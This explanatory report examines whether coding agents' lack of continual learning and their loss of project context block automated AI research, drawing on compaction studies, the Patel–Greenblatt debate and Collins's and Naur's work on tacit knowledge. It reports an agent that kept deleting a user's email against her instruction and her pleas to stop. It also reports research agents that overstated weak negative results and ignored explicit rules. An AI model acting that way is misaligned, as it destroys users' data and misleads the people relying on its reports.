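# Continual learning and accumulated project context as a barrier to automated AI research

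## What coding agents retain and lose between sessions

Continual learning is persistent improvement from experience during use, without serious loss of earlier abilities. People do this routinely at work. A researcher six months into a project is far more useful than in the first week, because they know which experiments failed and why, which parts of the code nobody trusts, and what the group is trying to achieve. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn a great deal during training but, unlike people, rather little from experience afterwards. Some writers infer that AI will automate programming well before it automates AI research. Whether they are right depends first on what current systems retain between sessions.

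A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results. Examples include Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. The model chooses each step, while the software around it supplies the tools and manages the text that reaches the model.

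Suppose a small research group is training a language model, and after 40,000 steps the run diverges. The loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, stops falling and rises sharply. A researcher opens a coding agent and asks it to find out why. The agent in this hypothetical example works the way Claude Code does.

### The weights and the context window

A coding agent can list common causes of a training problem before it opens any files, such as too high a learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model), corrupt data, or values too large for their number format. That knowledge is stored in the weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Many running copies of a model, called instances, share the same weights. Each agent therefore starts with the same knowledge as thousands of others,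 and nothing one of them discovers reaches the rest through the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praise or correction in a chat doesn't change the weights either.

The model's weights contain nothing about this group's run, so the agent has to read the training script, the configuration file and the log. All of it goes into the context window, the text a model can attend to at one time. The window is measured in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic lists windows of 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words, for most of its recent models. An agent's window also has to hold the conversation, its own replies and the output of every command it runs, which leaves less room for these files.

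By midday the agent has become better at this problem. It went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the half-trained model) from before the spike and restarted with half the learning rate, but the loss spiked again. It skipped the data just before the spike, which made no difference. It then found that the values in one layer rise slowly for about two thousand steps beforehand. Each result changes what it tries next. This is in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using material in its context window, with no change to its weights. Transformer traces the first demonstration in a language model to OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020. In-context learning may be all the learning the agent needs for a problem it can solve within a day.

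The project context a coding agent accumulates lasts for one session. A session is one run of the agent, from an empty or freshly loaded context window until that window is cleared.

### Compaction and the lost instruction

The context window can fill up before the agent finds the cause. When it does, Claude Code automatically compacts the session, replacing older parts with a summary to free room. It then rereads up to five of the most recently modified files that the agent has read or edited, but restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. The summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, as may any instruction that exists only in the conversation.

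Suppose a researcher tells an agent not to change the shared data loader because another team's run depends on it. Hours later, evidence starts to suggest that the data loader is at fault. If the summary of the session has omitted the researcher's instruction, the agent's context window no longer contains any warning against changing the loader.

Something like this seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, who had connected an AI agent, OpenClaw, to her email. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the agent lost the instruction, and it kept deleting mail while she typed messages telling it to stop and then ran to her computer.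 The explanation that compaction removed the instruction is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her. She was also not certain of the whole story. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one.

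Controlled tests make the diagnosis plausible. In one evaluation, *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) used 126 constraints that people had written into GitHub issues, paired with records of coding agents at work. Retention after compaction was 28.6 percent at best. In experiments from *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents worked under three rules. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

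The same experiments help explain why this is easy to overlook. For models with million-token windows, task scores barely changed when the experimenters forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The summaries preserve the goal, which is mostly what benchmarks score. But in records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Saving the full earlier text to a file where the agent could look it up did not consistently improve on the ordinary summary.

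That imbalance hurts an investigation more than a building task. With the diverging run, the request fits in one line, and nearly everything else the researcher has told the agent is about how to investigate, what to distrust and what not to touch.

### What the files carry over

After a researcher clears a coding agent's context window, the new session starts without the earlier conversation history. The agent can recover information from the old session only if it is on disk and something loads it into the new context window.

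Much of a project stays on disk between sessions, including the code with yesterday's edits, the training logs, and the checkpoints. Claude Code also comes with a memory scaffold, which is software around a model that stores notes or records outside the context window and brings them back when needed. The scaffold includes a file named CLAUDE.md, where people write standing instructions such as build commands, conventions, and things to always do. The rule about the data loader belongs in this file. Each new session loads the file at the start, and if it sits at the top of the project, the software reads it in again after every compaction.

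The other part is a set of notes that the model writes for itself. Anthropic sorts them into four kinds: the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work and decisions that can't be derived from the code or its history, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. At the start of a session, the agent loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever is smaller, and has to open the detailed notes itself. It doesn't save notes in every session, and it skips whatever it could work out again from the code, which Anthropic says includes debugging fixes.

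That is reasonable for ordinary programming, because the fix is in the code. But a failed attempt often leaves no such trace. For example, if an agent halves the learning rate, sees the loss blow up and restores the old value, the configuration file shows no sign of the attempt. The agent may or may not record the result in its notes as a fact about ongoing work. If it doesn't, it starts the next session knowing only what any other instance of the model would, and the learning rate is again one of the first things it suspects.

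OpenAI's *Memories* describes a Codex feature, off by default, that converts earlier threads (Codex's word for conversations) into local files. Once a user turns it on, Codex writes these files in the background after a thread has been idle for a while, and it skips short threads. A session that starts ten minutes after the last one may therefore begin before the notes exist. OpenAI advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md, a file of human-written instructions, or in other documentation stored with the code.

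Claude Code saves every message, command and result in a transcript, which it deletes after a set period. Until then, the researcher can resume yesterday's session or copy its history into a new one. A fresh session starts without that history in its context window, so the break between sessions is partly a choice. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends keeping one long-lived thread for work that one expects to revisit, though this costs more to run than a short new thread. Even then, a long enough project outgrows the window, and its history has to be compacted again.

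When people start afresh, they rely on a handover, which passes work from one instance or session to the next through files. A handover can also pass on mistakes. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással" kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model playing a video game noted a building's location incorrectly and kept getting lost.

Context that nobody wrote to a file is a harder problem. Project context is what someone working on a project knows about its code, history, aims, constraints and failed attempts. Duke University's teaching page *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* gives the example of the request "Make the chart clearer", which may depend on earlier decisions about which data file has the full totals and whether the figures for 2026 are partial. Anyone could write those facts down in a minute. Other project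 context is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. For example, a senior colleague may glance at a loss curve and say it looks like a data problem, but be unable to explain why. No file contains that knowledge, so the agent never had it.

### Two senses of continual learning

Under a narrow definition of learning, an agent that reads yesterday's notes does not learn from experience. Transformer uses "learning" to mean a model updating its weights, and compares today's systems to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories. He tattoos clues on his body and can check them later, but he doesn't get any better.

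Companies have a reason to keep a model's weights fixed, because training a neural network on new material can make it lose earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The network stores what it knows across the same set of weights, so changing them to learn something new can damage what it learned before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. Fixed weights remain the norm in late 2026, though Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that Google Research has published a method for moving recent information into the weights during scheduled offline phases.

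In its broad usage, "continual learning" covers any lasting change, wherever it happens. A group of AI safety researchers proposed in 2026 that an agent is an effective continual learner to the extent that it undergoes persistent updates constantly while in use, learns useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently, and does not catastrophically forget what it could already do. Whether an agent updates at all is close to a yes-or-no question, but how well it learns is a matter of degree.

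Persistence and forgetting are separate conditions because they fail in different ways. Clearing a context window removes what the model learned there but leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas bad training overwrites an ability the model already had. On this view, learning doesn't have to be permanent to count as persistent. It would be enough for a context window to hold a project of several months, and for the model to use all of it well, even if someone cleared the window at the end.

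The same researchers list five places where an update can go, and the diverging run has a use for each:

- Weights: the group could train the model further on its own logs and reports.
- Context window: the agent reads the results of earlier restarts and acts on them.
- Memory banks, meaning stores outside the window: the agent saves a note that halving the learning rate did not help.
- Scaffold, the program that calls the model and arranges its work: someone changes it so that every restart begins with a check on the layer where the trouble showed.
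- Tools: the agent writes a script that compares two checkpoints, and later sessions find it ready to use.

Some automated research systems use a more specialised store called a program database. It holds candidate programs and their scores, and an automated search picks its next starting points from among these programs.

From here on, this report uses "continual learning" in the broad sense, because what matters for research is whether the work improves with experience, wherever the improvement is stored. Current agents are already continual learners in a weak form, since they can keep lessons in a file like CLAUDE.md. Researchers still dispute whether agents also need continual learning in the narrow sense, which requires changes to the weights. Even the researchers who proposed the broad definition suspect that some of the learning will need such changes, because models struggle with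 many interrelated matters in the context window and because it is hard to know which lesson to take from a past success or failure.

### Automating coding and automating research

Automating coding means having a specified program written without a human programmer. Someone has already decided what the program should do, and a test can usually show whether it does. "Record the size of the values in every layer at every hundredth step" is a coding task. Nearly all the context it requires is in the code, where an agent starting a new session can find it in a few minutes.

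Automating research also means automating the work of choosing questions, designing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to do next. Somebody had to think of looking at the layers. If the run survives after a change, somebody has to judge whether the change removed the cause or the restart was lucky, and whether three more restarts are worth the computing time. The group may also ask whether the design is worth rescuing, given what it wants the model for and how a similar one behaved last spring. That question can't be settled by running a test suite, and much of the relevant information is project context that tends not to be recorded in files. People who think the lack of continual learning will hold up automated research have these tasks in mind.

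In practice the two kinds of work are mixed. The cause of the divergence may be one wrong constant in the code. After two days spent finding it, correcting it is a coding task that takes a minute.

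## The argument that lost context blocks automated research

The argument reached a wide audience through Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) reports spending more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his production work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) He wanted the tools to turn automatic transcripts into readable prose, find clips worth posting and help him draft essays. He rated them five out of ten and thought that impressive, but it bothered him that they did not improve.

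### Patel's saxophone students

A human editor who started at five out of ten would have improved. Patel's editors got good by noticing small things for themselves, such as what the audience responds to, and nobody had to design a training exercise for each part of the job. He thinks this ability to build up context, examine failures and pick up small improvements does more to make people useful at work than raw intelligence does. So he still pays a person to tidy his transcripts, although a model can technically do it.

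To explain why better instructions don't fix this, Patel imagines teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns by playing, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. In Patel's version, each student gets one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. That student fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for the one after. However good the notes get, nobody learns to play. Patel thinks anyone who keeps rewording a model's instructions is in this teacher's position.

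He grants that models learn within a session. When he drafts an essay with one, its first suggestions are bad, but they improve after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result. That improvement is lost when the session ends. Even within a session, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation he had worked out with it before its context was compacted into a summary, because the summary omitted the reason for the change.

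The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks these problems are more solvable than Patel suggests. A comment in the code can explain why the optimisation is there, and a set of Patel's past rewrites can go into the context window at the start. In the saxophone example, someone working with a model can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as they like, with notes as long as several books. They can also build tools, and Mowshowitz is confident that with enough work he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone. These are good answers when somebody already knows what is worth keeping, but researchers in the middle of an investigation often don't know that.

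### Hunches and research experience

Patel was writing about office work in general. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee applies the argument to research. As a small test, he pasted one of his unpublished essays into ChatGPT. After nine paragraphs, it confidently named him as the author, but when he asked how it knew, it couldn't point to a single phrase or habit. Lee concludes that models and people both have tacit knowledge, which he calls implicit, but only people keep adding to theirs throughout the day.

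Lee says his publishable ideas often start as hunches that he is convinced of well before he can show why. He believes scientists work the same way. An agent might form something like a hunch during a session, but if it can't put the hunch into words or code, the hunch won't be in the files it leaves for the next instance. Lee compares this to an office that gets a different temporary worker every week.

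As an intern at Google in 2010, Lee read for weeks before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database. He concedes that a coding agent would have done the reading much faster. Most of the knowledge he lacked at Google was already written down, so his case against AI scientists has to rest on knowledge that isn't. His evidence for the importance of that unwritten knowledge is introspection, and he calls the idea that half-formed thoughts are the raw material of original insight "a strong hunch".

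Subramani, Arike and colleagues, the safety researchers who proposed the broad definition of continual learning, use AI research as their main example in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026). They point out that human researchers write proposals, code and papers, see what works, and extract lessons they can reuse. They cite advice from Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, that each result in a project carries far more information than whether it succeeded or failed. Telling an agent to make predictions, check them and keep a research log sometimes helps, but getting it to pick out the important lesson and absorb it is still an unsolved problem.

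Subramani and colleagues also observe that AI agents collectively gather research experience much faster than any person, yet still can't carry a project from start to finish as well as a capable person with years of practice. This gap is what we would expect if most of that experience goes to waste, but also if the agents have some other weakness. Subramani and colleagues think major advances in AI may not require a breakthrough in continual learning.

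### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Good research depends on context and judgment that people build up over months.
2. People cannot write much of this down.
3. Present agents carry forward only what is in their files or already in their weights.
4. No available substitute closes the gap.

Therefore agents that code well will not soon do research alone.

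Premise 3, on what agents carry forward, is the easiest to accept because it describes how the products work. If anything, it overstates how much agents retain, since in the compaction tests they lost most of the constraints that people had written down for them.

The claim that research depends on months of experience (premise 1) covers both general judgment, such as knowing when a result is too weak to publish, and knowledge of the particular project. A company might train general judgment into a model in advance, using other people's past projects. Nobody can train in knowledge of the particular project beforehand, because the project hasn't happened yet.

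Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, come closest to testing whether agents can do research without continual learning or accumulated project context. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. The original papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, and the reviewers rejected both.

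The agents proposed research directions that closely resembled those of the human authors, so their ideas were not the main problem. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some of them synthetic, and presented negative results as findings although the experiments were too small to support them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Good engineering with poor research is what we would expect if Patel's and Lee's argument is right. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written them.

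Lee's own test complicates the claim that people cannot write much of this knowledge down (premise 2). ChatGPT learned Lee's style from his published articles, well enough to recognise him, without anyone describing the style to it. Text can therefore pass on knowledge that no sentence in it states. A year of training logs might likewise contain whatever a senior colleague sees in a loss curve, even if the colleague can't describe it. But ChatGPT's learning happened during training, and it is less clear how much a model can absorb this way from its context window. Patel saw a little of it when one rewritten paragraph improved the next suggestion. Other knowledge is easy to write down, but people don't bother. For example, one line in the code would have preserved the reason for Patel's optimisation.

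The remaining premise, about substitutes (premise 4), is the one people disagree about most. The most pessimistic view comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in the discussion of *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Suppose a company removed all trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training text. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail if someone then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that go beyond them.

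Byrnes thinks this because a model produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and every pass starts from the same weights. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes thinks the whole chain has more steps than one pass can take in sequence. If the model writes notes to itself, the next pass has to make sense of those from the beginning too. A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, and she would begin to understand pages that had made no sense to her before.

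If Byrnes is right, writing down everything researchers know would hardly help, because an agent could not make proper use of even a complete record. Nobody has run the experiment. A commenter in the same discussion, whom another participant calls Alex, agrees that current models would fail it, but thinks training could teach a model to write explanations that its own later passes can use. The commenter also doubts that AI research requires learning this deep, because fields such as statistics and deep learning already have well-developed concepts that models know from training, and many possible improvements to AI need little beyond them.

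That second point seems right for a case like the diverging training run. Finding the cause takes a few dozen specific facts about earlier restarts, but no new mathematics. A model can understand each fact on first reading if someone kept a record of it.

Others expect the existing substitutes to become good enough. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, newer models make better use of written memory and long context windows, and the combination should be quite useful by 2027 if those trends continue. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* describes very long context as an "angle of attack" on the problem. Patel objected to training as a substitute because someone would have to build a custom practice environment for every part of a job. He added in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies now pay for such environments to teach models to use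 web browsers and Excel, and that this makes little sense if the companies are close to a system that learns as people do.

All this concerns what is available now, so premise 4 is the one most likely to become false with time.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from this argument, and each requires something different from the premises.

| Conclusion | Months of experience (1) | Unwritable knowledge (2) | What agents carry forward (3) | Substitutes (4) |
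|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot automate research without continual learning | Indispensable | Required, unless agents also cannot use a full written record | True of every agent without continual learning | All possible substitutes fail |
| AI can automate research without it, but at much greater cost | Saves a lot of work | Not required | True of present agents | Some work, but they are expensive |
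| People stay in the loop for some years | Matters for some decisions | Not required, if people leave enough unrecorded | Stays true for some years | Fall short for some years |

The claim that automation is impossible without continual learning depends on how continual learning is defined. In the broad sense, it includes any memory system that lets an agent improve over a project. The claim is then close to a truism, because any working substitute would count as continual learning. The claim is much stronger in the narrow sense, which requires changes to the weights, and it needs something like Byrnes's prediction to support it.

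The conclusion about cost is stronger. Lee accepts that an agent might make progress even on fairly hard problems by reading its notes, acting and writing new notes thousands of times. Each round uses computing time, and an agent that never learned of a failed experiment may run it again. This doesn't establish that the agent would cost more than a person. Mowshowitz points out that employers also spend heavily on training people, some of whom don't earn back their cost for years, and that almost nobody has yet made a similar investment in an AI worker.

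Lee draws only the weakest conclusion, that people will have to do the deep thinking "for at least the next few years". It is also the hardest to use as evidence that lost context is the cause, because people would stay involved if agents reasoned badly or if managers didn't trust them.

Any conclusion with "soon" or "some years" in it also needs an assumption about the speed of progress, which is not among the four premises. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 forecast, raised this in a comment on Patel's essay, and Mowshowitz reproduces the comment. Kokotajlo expects research on algorithms to speed up once AI is superhuman at coding, with better continual learning as one of the results. On that view, automated coding helps remove the obstacle to automated research.

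### Weak agency as the rival diagnosis

The strongest objection comes from another commenter on the page of Patel's essay, whom Mowshowitz identifies as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt agrees with much of the essay but thinks that, on most useful tasks, AI is limited by something other than its inability to learn on the job. When he wrote, in mid-2025, AI agents working alone on software could not match a person given three hours. Nobody builds up months of project context in three hours, so its absence can't explain the failure. Greenblatt attributed it to the models being bad agents, or just generally confused. A good agent in this sense can pursue a goal through many steps, notice when a plan isn't working and change it. He also expects AI to automate AI research before it learns from experience as efficiently as the best people do, by using far more computing and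 practice to compensate.

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert likewise argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for AI's current path.

Progress in coding has since supported Greenblatt's view. A year later, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering for a research project even though their weights were fixed. This is only weak evidence against Patel and Lee, who can reply that coding never depended heavily on unwritten context. The agents' research failures in the same experiment are more informative, and several seem to come from weak agency.

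Better memory would not obviously have helped with two of the agents' failures, since they already had the relevant information. The agents were required to send their drafts to AI reviewers and did so over dozens of rounds. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later found, and the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget left, although they could see how much they had spent and were encouraged to use the rest. The failure that best fits lost context is what Kirgis and colleagues call instruction drift, in which the agents ignored explicit rules, such as how long to explore and how long the paper could be. When the researchers repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, nearly all the same failures recurred. They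 plan to test some newer models.

For projects of about a week, the evidence leans towards Greenblatt. Defenders of the context argument can answer that weak agency is partly a result of not learning. People learn when to abandon a direction by staying too long with a few bad ones, and an agent that forgets its failures can't learn this way. Greenblatt comes close to saying this himself. He says AI is worse than people at judging whether its own work went well and at learning much from each attempt, both of which are part of learning on the job.

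I think this answer is only half right. It holds for what a researcher can learn only on the project at hand. But if an agent can acquire the judgment it needs by practicing on old projects before release, every instance will have it from the first day, as happened with coding.

To tell the two diagnoses apart, a study could give the same files to agents and skilled researchers who are all new to a project, then follow them for several months to see when a gap opens. If the agents trail from the first afternoon, and newer models narrow the gap without any memory of the project, the problem is weak agency. If the agents keep up for the first week but fall behind as the people gain experience, and newer models fall behind at about the same point, the problem is a failure to learn. Kirgis and colleagues didn't compare the agents with human newcomers. Their graders had already spent months on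 the questions, so the experiment can't show whether a good researcher with only six days would have done better.

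## Tacit knowledge in science and in machine learning

The idea that people cannot write down much of what they know (premise 2) is older than AI. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that we know more than we can tell. We recognise a friend's face but cannot list the features we go by, and most people who ride a bicycle could not explain how they stay up. Polanyi thought that much scientific skill is like this and that students learn it by working alongside someone who has it.

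The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades looking for tacit knowledge in laboratories. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) uses the term for both knowledge that scientists cannot put into words and knowledge they have not yet put into words. The difference matters for AI because people could still write down the second kind.

### Laboratories that could not build from papers

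In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser, later known as the TEA laser, that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much above half that pressure. The equipment cost no more than about £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from.

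Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Often they had to visit more than once. The contact also needed experience building the laser: scientists twice described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built it himself.

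Some of what the papers left out was mundane. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a large capacitor that connects to the laser's top electrode. A circuit diagram shows this connection but not how long the lead should be, so someone working from the diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead is then too long, and its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) stops the laser from working. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

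In other cases the experts didn't know what mattered either. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found such machining impossible. A third built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

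Scientists also withheld information on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Competitors had already put some of the missing knowledge into words and withheld it, so not every failure is evidence of tacit knowledge. Collins doesn't claim that building the laser from publications was impossible, and he says he chose a new, experimental field because it suited his argument. While he was writing, an American laboratory was about to try, using an unusually detailed article with scale drawings and part numbers, though it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

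Secrecy explains less in his sapphire study, because the expert came to help. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly it loses energy as it vibrates. A crystal with a high Q rings for a long time, and physicists wanted such a material for the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire as high as 400 million. Groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland could not get values above about 50 million, and some in the West doubted the Russian figures.

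In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high quality factor (Q). The Glasgow group then spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left with them, and got a Q of about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. They could reasonably have given up, but they carried on because they had watched him work and trusted him. In June 1999, after another week with Checkhov, they measured a Q above 100 million, and a member of the group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

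Much of what the Glasgow group had learned consisted of odd details. Checkhov hung the crystal in a very short loop of fine Chinese silk, whereas they had used steel piano wire. For exploratory runs, he pumped the vacuum chamber for half as long as they did. The thread needed grease, so he used lard or ran the thread across the bridge of his nose. Not everyone's skin worked, and the group began to distinguish "Fred-grease" from "George-grease" in their notebooks. They said that, most of all, they had learned patience. They had been inclined to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning, but Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

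Collins has since put nearly all of this into words. The exception is the sort of judgment one experimenter made when he looked at the band of grease on the crystal and decided there wasn't quite enough. He could only say that there was a feel for it.

But Glasgow had access to some of the written part all along. A book by the Russian group mentioned pork fat at the points of contact and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread. Collins points out that readers could easily take the drawing for a schematic. He calls this kind of problem mismatched salience, where the expert doesn't realise that a detail needs explaining and the learner doesn't know to ask about it. An agent reading a year of someone else's project notes is in much the same position, because the notes may contain the fact it needs among many others without marking it as important.

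Collins suggests a low-effort partial remedy, in which papers report how hard an experiment was. He invents the example of a result that first took 17 months and about 165 runs, and now takes about seven runs. A reader who knows this will not give up after ten failures. Research groups that run their experiments on computers can often get these numbers from their logs.

Neither study can show what share of research knowledge is tacit, because Collins picked cases where the transfer was difficult. They also don't show that contact is indispensable. An Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire. But without contact, a group may have to reinvent the method.

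### When the work is mostly calculation

Nuclear weapons design is somewhat closer to machine learning than greasing a thread is, because by the late 1980s the designers did much of their work on computers. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them back would have to repeat something like the original invention.

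The first physicists to work on the atomic bomb badly misjudged the job. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Robert Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that about three experienced theorists and as many younger ones could solve the bomb's theoretical problems. Within three years his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple. The Soviet Union then tried to copy the bomb, using a sketch, measurements and a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. It still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Britain also took longer than the original project, although some British scientists had worked on that project.

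These delays are weak evidence on their own. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, and that would have taken time even with perfect instructions.

The interviews with American designers are more relevant to AI research. Their programs ran to as many as a million lines and used some of the fastest computers in the world, but the designers insisted that the programs still required human judgment. One source said the programs explained at best 95 percent of the physics, and sometimes only 50 percent. A prediction within 25 percent of the measured explosive energy counted as pretty good, and sometimes a program gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. Someone had to judge how far to trust each calculation, and the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

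Machine learning researchers have a similar problem. Large training runs are expensive, so they try out ideas on small models and then have to judge which results will hold for large ones. But they are better placed than nuclear weapons designers were to learn from their mistakes. A nuclear test mostly gave designers the combined result of everything that happened in a very short time, while machine learning researchers can record thousands of quantities at every step of a training run and can usually afford to repeat a small run.

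Keeping data doesn't always preserve the ability to use it. According to the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005), one challenge for American weapons laboratories after nuclear testing ended was making sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long been buried in filing cabinets.

An experiment that the Livermore weapons laboratory ran in the 1960s is evidence for the other side. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them access only to unclassified technology and asked for a credible design. They produced one, but only on paper, and unwritten skill tends to be needed for building a working device. Even so, MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves allow that people prepared to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Adequate work may therefore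 need much less tacit knowledge than the best work.

### The theory that a program's text leaves out

Although a program is itself a text, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of the program, which he calls a theory. He takes the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone with a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is written as it is, and how best to fit in a change that nobody had planned for.

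Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design and the right to ask the first group for advice. In several major cases, the second group still proposed additions that would have wrecked the design, even though the existing structure already provided what they needed and the documentation discussed that structure at length. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

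This failure differs from the missing capacitor lead because the information was available and the second group had every reason to read it. The group understood the documents well enough to write a working extension, but not a good one.

Naur concludes from such cases that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running, and that rebuilding the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He would rather have a new team discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh. *Programming as Theory Building* (2016), a blog post named after his essay, describes his account of how programmers modify programs as directly relevant to most research software.

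Naur's claim of impossibility goes well beyond his evidence, two cases that he saw or heard about. He argues that to change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and that rules can't capture such resemblances, just as they can't capture what makes two faces or two tunes alike. He may be right about rules, but neural networks now recognise faces and tunes without anyone having written the rules, so his argument doesn't rule out a model learning to see resemblances between programs from many examples. Those examples could not, however, include decisions that a particular team never recorded.

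Coding agents also make Naur's preferred remedy more practical, since they can rewrite a program much faster than people can. That helps a software company more than a research group, because a new version of the training code will not contain the results of the group's failed experiments.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they are keeping it secret, haven't thought to write it down, or don't know what the reader lacks. Somatic knowledge lies in the body, like a cyclist's ability to balance. Collective knowledge lies in a community, and people acquire it by taking part. For example, a fluent speaker knows which words suit an occasion, but the right words change as other people's usage changes. Taber (2013),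 reviewing the book, reports that Collins compares the brains in a society to the neurones in a single brain, and individuals to parasites feeding on the society's knowledge.

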